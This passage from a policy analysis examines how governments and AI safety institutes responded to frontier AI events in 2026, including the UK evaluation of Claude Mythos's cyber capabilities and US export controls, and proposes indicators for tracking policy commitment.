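- On 30 September, the chairman of a Senate hearing on "rogue AI" suggested making developers pay for damage their systems cause (Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

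None of the three had produced a law by early December, so they count as attention, not commitment.

Whittlestone anticipated this kind of revival in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. Writing after the Paris summit, she suggested that a "stunning new capability or a high-profile AI failure" might bring interest back, and both occurred in 2026. She had also advised people to prepare policies in advance.

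Institutions that survived from 2023 did speed up one part of the response, the assessment of how dangerous Mythos was. Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to the model, and its results were public by 14 April, a week after the announcement (Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*). The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. Mythos averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model.

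The comparison was possible because the institute had tracked AI's hacking ability since 2023, with progressively harder tests. Before Mythos, it had already estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months (The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*). A government that began testing in April 2026 would have had no earlier results of its own to compare with.

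Institutions had less influence on decisions in the United States. The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, and its voluntary agreements with companies gave the White House a starting point. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that a leaked draft of Trump's order would have extended those agreements. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had also just asked for mandatory testing. But on 21 May, the White House cancelled the signing about three hours before the ceremony, after Sacks telephoned the president. Trump signed an order on 2 June.

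Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company disabled both for all customers. Concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive reportedly prompted the directive (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). The government also blocked the release of a new OpenAI model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of June. This was probably its most forceful action on frontier AI since 2023. It needed no new law and lasted less than three weeks.

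Just Security points out that Trump had discarded tools designed to reveal such dangers, including Biden's scheme for collecting companies' test results. The loss may not have mattered much with Mythos, because Anthropic announced the model's abilities itself, but it would matter more with a company that kept quiet. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that developers who discover dangerous biological capabilities in their models may now hesitate to approach the government.

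Events therefore determined when governments acted, and in Washington they also largely determined what the government did. Institutions mattered most where they had already built up knowledge or legal powers, as with the British tests and the EU's formal questions to OpenAI.

### Objections to using indicators

Governments can game public measures by announcing posts and leaving them empty, or by describing level funding as an expansion, as British ministers did in 2025. Filled posts and money approved by a legislature are harder to fake, though an agency can still relabel existing staff as AI specialists. Combining figures from different bodies, such as a legislature's budget and an agency's headcount, helps guard against this. Gaming is probably a minor problem for now because nobody rewards governments for scoring well, but a published ranking could change that.

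A more serious objection is that the indicators reward bureaucracy over results. This is partly right, because they measure how hard a policy is to undo, not whether it makes AI safer. Even Britain's well-staffed institute could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems, because its simulated networks had no active defenders. Rob van der Veer, a security specialist, told Goldman that vetting a model does not make the systems built on it secure. A count of the flaws developers fixed before release because of government tests would be better evidence of results, if governments published one.

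The indicators also have an American bias. The ladder of legal bases draws mostly on research about US agencies, and three of the legal basis indicator's seven false alarms were the British, Canadian and South Korean institutes. The money indicator has the opposite bias, because it favours governments that plan spending several years ahead, while Congress usually provides money one year at a time. A larger gap is that none of the cases is Chinese, so these results can't be used to judge China's policies.

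Finally, a durable policy may be a bad one. Barnett gives the example of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which passed with strong support from both parties. It banned breaking digital locks even where the copying itself was legal, and critics say this discouraged security research. It would have scored well for legal basis, as would a federal law that cancelled state AI rules without replacing them. Any judgement of depth should therefore come with a separate judgement of what the policy does. Because AI changes so fast, it can also be useful for a policy to be easy to revise. The five-year expiry date in the House bill on the US centre would make Congress revisit the subject, although it counts as a weakness under the legal basis indicator.

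### Measures worth tracking

The best measures to follow require someone to spend money, make an effort or take a public decision. The thresholds below are judgement calls, but fixing them in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The relevant document for the first is the statement that accompanies the final spending law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* is only one chamber's version.

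| Measure | Source | What would change one's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the US centre in fiscal 2027 | Statement accompanying the final spending law | $20 million or more, without the words "up to", would be a real commitment; another $10 million would suggest that Congress's interest is still mostly talk |
| The US centre's leadership and reports | NIST's website | A permanent director and four published frontier evaluations by 30 September 2027 would suggest that the halt in 2026 was temporary |
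| Technical staff in Britain and the EU | UK government progress reports; European Commission statements | Fewer than 75 in Britain would suggest fading interest; more than 80 on frontier safety in the EU would suggest serious enforcement |
| The EU's response to the 2026 hacks | European Commission announcements | No decision by August 2027 on whether the companies broke the AI Act would make its frontier duties look much weaker |
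| Penalties in South Korea | Science ministry notices | A grace period that runs past January 2028 would make the high-compute duties look symbolic |
| A federal frontier law in the United States | Congress.gov, the official record of bills | An enforceable duty on developers by the end of 2028 would show that congressional attention can turn into commitment |
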